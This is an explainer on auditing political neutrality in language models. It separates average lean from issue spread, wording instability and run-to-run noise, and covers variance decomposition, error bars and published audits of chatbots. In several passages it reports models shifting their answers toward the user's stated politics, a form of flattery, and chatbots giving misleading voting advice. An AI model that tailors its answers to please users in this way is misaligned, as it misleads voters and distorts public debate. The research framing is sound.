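# Lean, Spread and Instability: How to Measure Political Neutrality in Language Models

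## What does an average political score leave out?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to a prompt. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters word the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton research group. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported just before the 2026 midterm elections that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A political audit tests whether a model takes sides.

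In most audits, the auditor puts political questions or statements to the model, places each answer on a left-to-right scale, and averages the positions. Many auditors use the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire from 2001 with 62 statements and four possible answers to each. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that a weighted sum of the answers gives one coordinate for economics and another for social questions.

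Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, use a score that is easier to calculate by hand. They take the share of left-wing statements a model agrees with and subtract the share it disagrees with, then do the same for right-wing statements. The final score is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two, and ranges from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, which gives 0.4, and agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, which gives −0.2. Its final score is (−0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.3.

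Since 2023, such audits have mostly placed models left of centre. *POW* (2025) cites an early study in which 14 of 15 political orientation tests put ChatGPT on the left, and a 2024 follow-up that put 23 of 24 models there. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found the same result for six newer models on three different questionnaires. Grok is the usual exception, but the general finding has held across many methods.

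### Terms

An average mixes several things that need separate names. The examples below use a scale from −1 to +1, with 0 as the neutral point. Most concern a proposal to raise the minimum wage, where support counts as left.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A test that puts political questions or tasks to a model and scores the answers for political bias | A researcher puts 62 statements to a chatbot and scores each reply |
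| Item | One question, statement or task in an audit, whatever its wording | "Raise the minimum wage" and "Should the minimum wage go up?" are one item |
| Neutral point | The position an audit treats as unbiased | The middle of the scale, the average voter, or equal treatment of two sides |
| Lean | The average signed distance of the answers from the neutral point; negative is left, positive is right | Answers of −0.6 and +0.2 give a lean of −0.2 |
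| Issue spread | How far a model's stable positions differ from one item to another | Always −0.5 on wages, always +0.5 on policing |
| Wording instability | How far the answer to one item moves when wording, answer format, option order or language changes and the meaning does not | −0.5 to the statement about wages, +0.1 to the question |
| Run-to-run variation | How far the answer moves when the auditor repeats exactly the same prompt | −0.5 on one run, −0.3 on the next |
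| Erratic variance | Wording instability and run-to-run variation together: movement that nothing relevant to the question explains | Both of the movements just above |
| User accommodation | Systematic movement of answers with the identity, views or arguments of the person asking | −0.5 to a trade unionist, +0.3 to an employer |
| Extremity | How far individual answers lie from the neutral point, whatever their direction | −0.8 and +0.8 are equally extreme |
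| Signed and unsigned scores | A signed score records which side an answer favours, so opposite errors cancel; an unsigned score records only the size of the error, so they add up | Errors of −0.4 and +0.4 average 0 when signed and 0.4 when unsigned |
| Debiasing | Any change to a prompt, to training or to a model's internal activity that aims to reduce political bias | A developer adds a standing instruction to present both sides |

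### Five models

The audit tests five imaginary models. It gives model B each kind of wording equally often and pairs model D with as many left-wing users as right-wing ones.

| Model | Answers | Lean | Extremity | What moves the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| B | +0.8 or −0.8 to the same item | 0 | 0.8 | The wording |
| C | +0.8 on half the items, −0.8 on the other half | 0 | 0.8 | The issue |
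| D | −0.8 to left-wing users, +0.8 to right-wing users | 0 | 0.8 | The user |
| E | Always −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Nothing |

Ranking these models by lean makes E the most biased and the other four perfectly neutral, even though B, C and D never give anyone a moderate answer. An unsigned score reverses this, since it gives B, C and D 0.8 and E only 0.2. The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is also unsigned, running from 0 to 1 with lower scores better. But an unsigned score gives B, C and D the same mark, although they go wrong in quite different ways. Telling them apart requires the variance of the answers as well as their average.

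The zero averages for B and D also depend on which prompts the auditor uses. An auditor who tries only one wording will score B at +0.8 or −0.8. If the prompts don't say who is asking, D's score will depend on which kind of user it answers for by default.

B harms anyone who relies on a single reply, whatever their politics. Two voters can ask the same question in different words and get opposite answers. They can't allow for this slant as they would for a newspaper's known slant, because its direction depends on how they word the question. The European rights group Liberties reports that when researchers tested chatbots on the Hungarian election, identical questions sometimes got very different answers, and the same party could get very different match percentages. This is variation between runs rather than between phrasings, but the voter is no better off. Language can have a similar effect.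 In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), the same 62 statements produced an average stance of −1.10 in English, −2.49 in Portuguese and +1.22 in Northern Sotho, on that audit's own scale.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters, and found that moderate overall scores often came from strongly partisan positions that offset each other. For example, Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Someone who asks it only about policing sees the conservative position without the liberal ones that offset it in the average.

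Parties can lose out too. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Euronews, 2025). In more than 56% of cases the top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, while the Christian Democratic CDA hardly appeared, even for voters whose views matched it perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025). The test scored recommendations rather than positions on issues, so it only resembles C. Still, a far-right and a left-wing recommendation average out near the centre, so an average would hide the fact that parties there were missing.

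D tells people what they already think. That harms users who wanted a check on their views, and it may harm public debate if each side comes to believe that an impartial machine agrees with it. The effect in ordinary use looks small so far. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 American ChatGPT users ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is much larger when users state their politics. Models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan survey questions that Törnberg and Schimmel used. That figure fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

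Some would not call D biased. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors its user's bias, as one way to approximate neutrality, but notes that it can reinforce that bias.

E gives everyone the same small push, which disadvantages citizens and parties on the right. This is a concern at scale because a uniform tilt does not cancel out over millions of conversations. Real models can also tilt the other way. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters and found that its recommendations favoured the far-right AfD and disfavoured smaller parties such as Die Linke and the BSW. The University of Copenhagen's news item *Researchers* (2026) reports that all of the most popular chatbots in Denmark favoured certain parties when researchers asked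 them whom to vote for.

It is less clear how much a subtle political lean changes people's minds. In a randomised experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average, but the experiment detected persuasion only when the model had been instructed to argue one side. This somewhat weakens the case against E, but it does not show what years of use would do, and explicit voting advice can cause harm more directly.

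### The disputed neutral point

All of these leans are measured on the assumption that 0 is neutral. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and auditors have tried several neutral points.

The simplest neutral point is the middle of the questionnaire's own scale. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that the centre of the Political Compass matches the average opinion of any public, because its statements have hardly changed since 2001 and mainstream opinion differs between countries. The scoring can also pull meaningless answers towards the centre. Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views are a political position too. The answer format may also create a lean by itself. For example, a model that must agree or disagree with more regulation of corporations cannot reply that both sides have a point.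 *The Neutral Mask* (2026) instead gave the chat version of one model 84 open-ended prompts and got balanced text every time, which suggests that some of the left lean in earlier audits came from forcing a choice.

Another candidate is the public, or the people it elects, but the result depends on which public is chosen. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the same models looked moderate beside Supreme Court justices and strikingly liberal beside a national sample of voters. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) places models among real parties by comparing votes and finds them left-leaning or centrist, but a map of parties does not show which position is neutral. Disagreement with referendum results doesn't necessarily indicate a political lean either. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models voted on 48 Swiss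 referendums, and their agreement with the popular result ranged from 60.4% for Grok to 97.9% for GPT-5.4. Grok's low agreement had little to do with left or right, since it voted yes only three times and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate.

Some auditors test whether a model treats two sides equally instead of defining a central position. Anthropic sends a model matching requests from opposing camps and compares the quality of its help. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) justify this approach in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* by arguing that a person who hates cats is not biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally. Equal treatment allows strong opinions, but someone has to decide what counts as a matching pair (Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan), and a model can look balanced by hedging equally on everything.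 Equal treatment is also misleading when one side has stronger evidence. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) counts false equivalence between strong and weak claims as a failure of neutrality. It argues that neutrality "does not admit a single scalar definition" and sets a separate editorial standard for each type of prompt.

Wikipedia's rule handles unequal evidence better, because it requires articles to represent significant views in proportion to their standing in reliable sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) bases its definition of neutrality on that rule. But applying the rule requires deciding which views are significant and which sources are reliable, and the two sides often disagree about both.

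Readers can also judge whether an answer is neutral. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of chatbot answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define the neutral answer as the one that wins the most approval from both sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval as equal as possible. When 7,434 people rated answers on 20 issues, the two sides' approval of answers that gave each side a paragraph differed by less than 5% on average.

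Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the study Harrison describes, objects that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct. Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Their definition therefore gives no guidance on questions of fact.

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that developers should expect a left lean when they train models to be honest and harmless, because those aims overlap with left-wing principles, and that removing the lean would damage the model. This is persuasive where one side denies well-established facts, but much less so on the minimum wage, where being honest doesn't settle the answer.

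*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's view that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold at once, and that neutrality of effect is impossible. Fisher and colleagues note that even silence tends to favour the stronger side, and conclude that neutrality can only be a matter of degree.

The choice of neutral point greatly affects lean but hardly affects instability. Suppose the neutral point were moved to −0.2. E would then have a lean of 0, and A, B, C and D would each lean right by 0.2. Extremity would change too, because it is the distance from the neutral point. But B's answers would still jump by 1.6 when the wording changes, C's two sets of positions would still be 1.6 apart, and so would D's answers to its two kinds of user.

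Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, make the same point with a shooting target seen from behind, where the bull's-eye is hidden but the scatter of the holes is still visible. An auditor can therefore measure B's instability without first deciding what neutrality is. The auditor still has to make two smaller judgements, about how to place answers on a scale and whether two wordings of an item mean the same thing.

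## How can a score be split into lean, spread and noise?

Behind the shooting target lies a short piece of arithmetic, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also use in their book *Noise* (2021). They divide the errors of human judges into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the scatter around that average. Suppose there is a right answer, and write each error as b + d, where b is the average error and d is whatever remains. The squared error is b² + 2bd + d². Over all the answers d averages zero, so the middle term disappears and this remains:

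mean squared error = bias² + variance

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* (Nesterak), Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it makes noise as serious a problem as bias. Model E from the previous section always answers −0.2, so its bias² is 0.04 and its variance is 0. Model B answers +0.8 or −0.8 depending on the wording, so its bias² is 0 and its variance is 0.64. By this measure B is sixteen times worse than E, although B's lean is zero. That ratio depends partly on the choice to square the errors, which makes one error of 0.8 count as much as sixteen errors of 0.2.

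The equation needs some care in politics because, as Hai-Jew (2023) points out in *Book review*, the book restricts it to judgments that have a true value and excludes evaluative ones. A political audit uses the neutral point in place of the true value, so every dispute about what is neutral affects the bias term but not the variance. Kahneman recommends that organisations measure the variance with a "noise audit", in which interchangeable employees all judge the same case. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was about 55%.

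Some of the variance in a political questionnaire reflects differences between issues rather than noise. Model C, which is far left on half the issues and far right on the other half, has the same variance as B (0.64), but its answers on each issue are consistent. Similarly, a burglar and a murderer should get different sentences, and only differences between sentences for the same crime are noise. The book divides this noise into three kinds. Level noise arises when some judges are harsher than others overall, pattern noise when some are harsher only on particular kinds of case, and occasion noise when the same judge differs from one day to the next. In an audit, each wording corresponds to a judge. A wording that pushes every answer to the left produces level noise, a wording that matters only on some items produces pattern noise, and differences between identical runs are occasion noise.

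### Four parts of an answer

A simple model of an audit separates these sources:

answer = lean + item effect + wording effect + run effect

Suppose a model's lean is −0.2. Its position on the minimum wage is 0.3 further left than that, the form of the question moves the answer 0.1 to the right, and chance moves it 0.05 to the left in this run. The recorded answer is −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.45, and the auditor sees only that total.

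Each of the three effects averages zero over all the items, wordings and runs the auditor might have used. If the effects are also independent of one another, their variances add up:

total variance = S + W + R

S is the variance of the item effects and measures issue spread. W is the variance across wordings within an item, R is the variance across identical runs, and W + R is the erratic variance. The model leaves out user accommodation, so the auditor has to keep the description of the user constant or add a term for it.

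Asking each item once gives the total and nothing else. To separate the parts, the auditor puts each item in k different wordings and runs each wording m times, then works upwards:

1. The variance between identical runs, averaged over all items and wordings, estimates R.
2. The auditor averages the runs of each wording. Within an item, the variance between these averages is W + R/m, because averaging m runs leaves some run-to-run variation behind. Subtracting R/m gives W.
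3. The auditor averages everything for each item. The variance between items is now S + W/k + R/(km), and subtracting the last two terms gives S.

For example, if S = 0.09, W = 0.04 and R = 0.01, the standard deviations are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With ten wordings and five runs of each, the three steps should produce variances of about 0.01, 0.042 and 0.0942 before the subtractions. An auditor who repeats a single wording many times would find the 0.01 correctly but would count the other 0.13 as issue spread, even though 0.04 of it comes from the choice of words.

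The subtractions matter most when there are few repeats. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested a similar correction on a set of mathematics problems with five answers to each. Without it, the estimated variance between questions was still off by about 70% with 2,000 resampled questions, because adding questions doesn't reduce an error that recurs on every question.

The general rule behind these steps is the law of total variance:

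variance of all answers = variance of the item averages + average variance within items

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, apply this kind of split to ordinary tests of ability for the US standards institute, NIST. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but the results varied in different ways. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others. On a logic task, the results varied less between questions and more within each question.

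Debevc and colleagues apply the law to the Political Compass. They calculate a model's coordinate under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other prompt features. The total variance is the uncertainty within each combination plus the variance between combinations, and they divide the latter among the separate features. Each coordinate already sums over all 62 statements, so the total variance doesn't include issue spread. It is a useful measure of how far the lean itself moves for erratic reasons, but it can't distinguish A from C.

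Identical runs are the easiest repeats to collect, but on their own they can be badly misleading. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model marked the same responses twice and gave exactly the same marks. The reliability was a perfect 1.000, and would have been however bad the marking was. Auditors often create this situation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The model then picks the most likely word every time, even if another was almost as likely. Debevc and colleagues found that lower temperatures did not remove the uncertainty and that much of it reappeared as sensitivity to the prompt, so an R of zero is not evidence that W is small.

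Two or three wordings are also too few to estimate W well. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports simulations with three phrasings each, in which the middle 90% of the reliability estimates ran from 0.667 to 0.988. An auditor could distrust the scores or think them almost perfect, depending on where in that range the estimate fell.

### How precise is the lean?

The standard error of the lean is the typical distance between the estimated lean and the lean that an unlimited number of items, wordings and runs would give. With n items, k wordings of each and m runs of each wording:

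standard error² = S/n + W/(nk) + R/(nkm)

The table uses the variances from the example. Its last column leaves out S/n, which is correct if the items in the audit are the only ones of interest.

| Design | Prompts | Standard error, items sampled | Standard error, items fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, asked once | 50 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| 50 items, one wording, ten runs | 500 | 0.051 | 0.029 |
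| 50 items, ten wordings, one run | 500 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| 200 items, asked once | 200 | 0.026 | 0.016 |

If the items are a sample, running each prompt ten times hardly improves the estimate. Ten wordings of each item help somewhat more, but even infinitely many would leave a standard error of 0.042, because the estimate still depends on which 50 items the auditor happened to pick. Asking 200 items once takes less than half as many prompts as the 500-prompt designs and is far more precise. Suppose the estimated lean is −0.08. With 50 items asked once, the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from about −0.18 to +0.02, so the model might not lean at all. With 200 items, it runs from −0.13 to −0.03.

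Asking each item only once is the most efficient way to measure lean, but an auditor who asks 200 items once each can't tell how much of the variance is issue spread and how much is noise.

Educational testers faced a similar problem with pupils, essay topics and examiners, and addressed it with generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out in 1972. A small first study, the G-study, varies everything that might affect the score and estimates how much variance each source contributes. The D-study then puts those variances into a formula like the one above to predict how precise any larger design would be. Researchers have begun to teach the method for AI. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* opens with a team that ranks ten models, reruns the same test the next day and gets a different ranking. For a political audit, the G-study could test 30 items in ten wordings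 with a few runs each, and the auditor could then spend the rest of the budget on new items.

Error bars based only on reruns are much too narrow. In the example, repeating the whole 50-item questionnaire with the same wordings would give leans with a standard deviation of only 0.014, about a quarter of the true standard error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds that several well-known AI benchmarks publish such intervals, and advises readers to treat them as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

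### Are the items fixed or sampled?

The two right-hand columns of the table correspond to what NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work by Keller and colleagues, calls "benchmark accuracy" (performance on exactly these questions) and "generalized accuracy" (performance on all questions like them). The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. In the example that gives √0.14/√50 = 0.053, which is right for sampled items but too large for fixed ones. To get the fixed-item figure of 0.032, an auditor needs repeated wordings to work out how much of the variance to leave out.

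Wang's example of a fixed set is a driving theory test with published questions, where learners need to know only the answers to those questions. A political equivalent is a voting-advice questionnaire for one election. If the claim is about how a chatbot would fill in that questionnaire, the items are the whole population and S drops out. The same is true of the 48 Swiss referendums in the previous section if the claim is only about those votes.

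Most auditors want to make a broader claim, such as that a model leans left. That claim extends to minimum wages, border controls and everything else the questionnaire left out, so they have to treat its items as a sample. In generalizability theory, this choice changes what the score means. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes that in essay marking, treating the tasks as fixed moves the variance between a person's results on different tasks out of the error and into the true score. Similarly, a model's unusual view on policing is part of what an audit measures when the items are fixed, but it is also a reason to doubt the average when they are a sample.

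But nobody drew the statements of the Political Compass at random from a list of all political questions. Treating them as a random sample accounts for chance variation in which statements were picked, but not for a slanted selection. If a questionnaire left out every issue on which models lean right, the standard error would be small and the measured lean would still be wrong.

Items also come in clusters. A model's answers to five questions on immigration are probably similar, and so give less information than five answers on unrelated subjects. Wang credits Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with a correction for this and with introducing the law of total variance to language model tests. The correction can be large. Suppose the 50 items cover ten topics with five items each, and 0.05 of the 0.09 variance between items is variance between topics. If the topics are a sample,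 the standard error with one prompt per item is √(0.05/10 + 0.04/50 + 0.05/50) = 0.082 instead of 0.053.

A sensible compromise is to fix the topics and sample the items within them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does something similar for school essays. It fixes the two types of task, which appear in every version of the test, and treats the particular tasks and the markers as samples. A political audit could publish a list of ten topics that it will always cover. The topic term then drops out of the standard error, which falls to 0.042 in the example, but the result applies only to those ten topics.

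### When more items do not help

The example assumed that each item has its own wordings, whose effects are unrelated to those on other items. In practice, auditors often wrap every item in the same template, such as an instruction to reply with only "agree" or "disagree". If the template pushes all answers slightly to the left, averaging across items doesn't remove the push.

Suppose that 0.01 of the 0.04 for wordings comes from the template and the other 0.03 is specific to each item. With one template and 50 items asked once, the standard error is √(0.01 + 0.13/50) = 0.112, twice the earlier figure. Quadrupling the number of items only reduces it to 0.103, while using ten templates on the original 50 items reduces it to 0.054. Even a small effect shared across items can therefore reverse the table's result, in which adding items was the most efficient choice.

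Messing's model separates a prompt's effect on all items from its effect on particular ones. It also accounts for any language model that scores the answers, since a scorer with a tilt affects every item too. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, the conventional standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. The problem gets worse with more data, as Messing showed in a simulation where language models scored pairs of chatbot answers. Messing treated the average over three scorers and five prompts as the true value. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one scorer and one prompt contained that value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of that one combination.

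### Why two-option answers hide the variance

Some audits allow only two answers, such as yes or no, and code the left-wing one as −1 and the right-wing one as +1. An auditor might then report the variance of all the answers beside the lean, hoping to show how consistent the model is. This adds nothing. The square of every answer is 1, so if the lean is L:

total variance = 1 − L²

A model that gives the left-wing answer 80% of the time has a lean of −0.6 and a variance of 0.64, regardless of how those answers are distributed across items. Two models with a lean of zero both have a variance of 1, even if one always gives the left-wing answer on half the items and the right-wing answer on the rest, while the other is equally likely to give either answer each time.

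Repeated prompts separate those two models. If the average answer to one item is a, the variance within that item is 1 − a². The firm model averages −1 or +1 on every item, so its erratic variance is 0 and its issue spread is 1. The coin-tosser averages 0 on every item, so its erratic variance is 1 and its issue spread is 0. Lean determines the total variance, but not how it divides between issue spread and erratic variance. Wang gives the same split for answers coded as correct or incorrect.

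If a developer debiases a model by moving its lean from −0.6 to 0 on two-option items, the total variance must rise from 0.64 to 1. This would happen even if every answer were perfectly stable, so the rise is not evidence that the model has become less predictable. An auditor testing the debiasing has to check whether the issue spread or the erratic variance grew.

Model A, which always takes the middle position, cannot exist on this scale because there is no middle answer. Scales with more options reduce the problem but don't remove it. On any scale from −1 to +1, the total variance can be at most 1 − L², so a model with a lean of −0.9 can't have a variance above 0.19. A model with a strong lean will tend to look more consistent than a moderate one because its scores have less room to vary.

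### How noise inflates unsigned scores

Unsigned scores stop opposite errors from cancelling, but they also turn noise into apparent bias. Imagine a model whose stable position on every item is exactly 0, with noise that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of its answers land on the left and half on the right, so the lean is 0. Once the auditor drops the signs, every deviation counts as positive, and the average absolute score is:

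0.5 × √(2/π) = 0.40

Less noise causes the same problem to a lesser degree. A neutral model with a noise standard deviation of 0.25 scores 0.20, the same as model E, whose position is always −0.2.

Noise also inflates the unsigned score less for a model that leans. If the stable position is −0.5 instead of 0, and the noise is still 0.5, few answers cross to the other side and the average absolute score is 0.58. The true gap between the two models is 0.5, but the gap in their unsigned scores is only 0.18. Noise therefore makes neutral models look biased and harder to distinguish from models that are biased.

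The 0.40 is wrong only as a description of the model's stable positions. For a voter who asks once, it correctly describes how far from neutral the answer will typically be, noise included. In this terminology, that typical distance is called extremity.

To estimate the average squared stable position across items, the auditor can divide each item's answers into two independent halves, average each half, and multiply the two averages. If the stable position is p and the noise in the halves is e and f, the product is (p + e)(p + f) = p² + pe + pf + ef. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the last three terms average zero over many items and only p² remains. Squaring a single answer would leave p² plus the noise variance.

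| Stable position | Four answers | Average of their squares | Averages of the halves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6, −0.4, +0.1, −0.3 | 0.155 | +0.10, −0.10 | −0.010 |
| −0.5 | −0.7, −0.2, −0.6, −0.5 | 0.285 | −0.45, −0.55 | 0.248 |

The true average of p² for these two items is 0.125. The products average 0.119 and the plain squares average 0.220. After taking square roots, the typical size of the stable positions is 0.34 with the correction and 0.47 without it, compared with a true value of 0.35. An estimate from only two items would normally be much rougher. The product for a single item can be negative, and the auditor should keep it negative, because replacing negative products with zero would inflate the estimate again. Wang uses a refinement that multiplies every pair of separate answers to the same question, so the result doesn't depend on how the answers are split into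 halves.

The halves must contain different wordings. If both use the same wording, its effect enters both averages and remains in their product. With the variances of the worked example and a lean of −0.2, the products should average 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 when the wordings differ and 0.17 when they are the same. A template shared by all the prompts would cause the same problem.

A similar error occurs when a formula for instability squares the scores without first subtracting their mean. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave models the answers of elected Swiss politicians to 60 questions and had them predict each politician's next answer. They define bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who actually said yes, and they measure "bias variability" over 50 paraphrases of each question.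 The printed formula for bias variability is the square root of the average squared bias. It should be a standard deviation, but it doesn't subtract the average bias. A model that was 50 points off under every paraphrase would get a variability of 50, even though rewording had no effect on it.

Haller and colleagues almost certainly used the correct formula for their published results. The base version of OLMo answered "no" to everything and had an average absolute bias of 50.8 points, but its reported variability is 1.9. The printed formula would have given a value near 50. Their findings are therefore probably sound, but anyone who uses the printed formula in a new audit will report a mix of lean and instability as instability.

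### A separate variance for each model

The calculations so far take one language model at a time. Comparing many of them requires a statistical model that covers them all. The standard kind gives each language model its own average but assumes that all of them are equally noisy. It therefore can't measure how much they differ in noise, which is one of the main things worth knowing in a political audit.

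Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas dropped it in 2008, in work on people who reported their moods many times a day. Their mixed-effects location scale model has two equations. One gives each person an average mood, and the other gives each person a variance, so that two people with the same average can differ in how much they swing. Applied to an audit, the equations would be:

average answer of a model = overall average + that model's deviation

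log of its noise variance = overall log variance + that model's deviation

Modelling the logarithm of the variance keeps the variance above zero. An auditor can add debiasing as a factor in the equations for lean and noise to estimate its effect on both in the same analysis. Fitting all the language models together also makes the estimates more stable for models with few repeats, because it pulls extreme values towards the group average.

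Political scientists face a similar problem with votes. They usually estimate a legislator's position on a left-right scale from how often the legislator votes with each side, assuming that all legislators follow their positions equally closely. Lauderdale (2010) allowed some to be less predictable than others. Suppose two legislators are both at −1, and a bill divides left from right at 0. If the random element in the first legislator's votes has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a left-wing vote is 84%. If the second legislator's has a standard deviation of 4, the chance is only 60%. A method that assumes a standard deviation of 1 for everyone would place the second legislator at about −0.25, so an erratic left-winger would look like a moderate.

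*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method, item response theory, to language models. It places six models and 105 test items on a common scale, gives more weight to the items that best separate liberal from conservative answers, and models refusals in a separate step so that declining to answer doesn't count as a moderate view. The weights apply to items, however, and the method doesn't estimate a separate variance for each model. Each item has 630 responses, but these come from only six models, with 105 responses each. That is plenty for studying run-to-run variation, but it provides much less information about differences between models than 630 separate respondents would.

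Unpredictable votes aren't necessarily noise. A legislator who always defends the local car industry will look erratic on a left-right scale despite being consistent, and model C would look erratic for the same reason. Researchers who study legislatures can't easily tell such consistency from noise, because a senator who votes on the same bill twice remembers the first vote. A language model can answer the same item a hundred times, each in a new conversation with no memory of the others, so an auditor can estimate its issue spread and its erratic variance separately.

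## How much do answers change with wording, format, language and repetition?

Most early audits gave a model the Political Compass test using a single prompt and made it pick one of the four answers. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) did check whether the wording mattered, by trying six more prompts and using six programs to paraphrase the statements. It judged the political opinions of the four models it tested "moderately stable".

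In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers flipped when the multiple-choice format forced a choice, according to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). The answers also changed with minimal paraphrases or when the models could reply in their own words.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceron and colleagues, also in 2024, argued that a model has a political worldview only if its answers are both stable under rewording and consistent across policy areas. Audits had previously treated these two properties as one. Model B does not meet the first condition. Model C from the first section does, because it answers every wording of an item the same way, but its far-left and far-right positions may not fit together.

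### Rewording the statements

The largest study of rewording is *Yes, no, maybe?* by Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024). They objected that most studies tried fewer than ten paraphrases of a question, so they used 500 for each Political Compass statement. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the paraphrases, according to the code page, ZurichNLP's *llm-response-stability*.

Testing hundreds of paraphrases helps because the wordings that flip an answer may be rare. If one paraphrase in 20 flips it, an auditor who tries ten has a 60% chance of seeing no flips, while one who tries 500 should see about 25.

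Haller and colleagues found that even models with high overall stability reversed their answers for certain paraphrases. Stability also differed considerably between statements within the same model, so a single figure for wording instability doesn't show which topics it comes from. Models tended to agree more with statements that had a positive tone, an effect unrelated to left or right. Some reversals may be legitimate, because a program that writes 500 paraphrases of a statement will probably change the meaning of a few.

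Such effects are easier to judge against the test's scale, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right) on economics and from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian) on social questions. Debevc and colleagues worked out the unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, and changing the answer to one of them from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" shifts that score by 1.11 points on average. The same change on one of the 43 social statements shifts the social score by an average of 0.47 points.

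In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested five models. Paraphrasing the English statements moved the economic scores of four of them 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, as much as completely reversing one or two of the 18 economic answers would.

### 300 ways to give the same test

Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages. They also varied the introduction to the test, the phrasing of the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the option labels (such as A–D or 1–4) and the order of the options. That makes 13,440 possible combinations when no political role is assigned. They sampled 300 of these with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the settings of each factor, so each language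 came up about 21 times. They ran all 62 statements with each sampled combination and repeated the whole exercise at three levels of numerical precision.

In the main experiment, the models didn't write anything. The prompt stopped where the answer would begin, and the score was calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the four permitted labels, rescaled to add up to 100%. If a model gives 60% to "agree" and 40% to "disagree", both count towards its score in that proportion. Reading the probabilities gives the run-to-run variation from a single pass, whereas an ordinary audit would record one answer per run and need many repeats to show that the other was nearly as likely.

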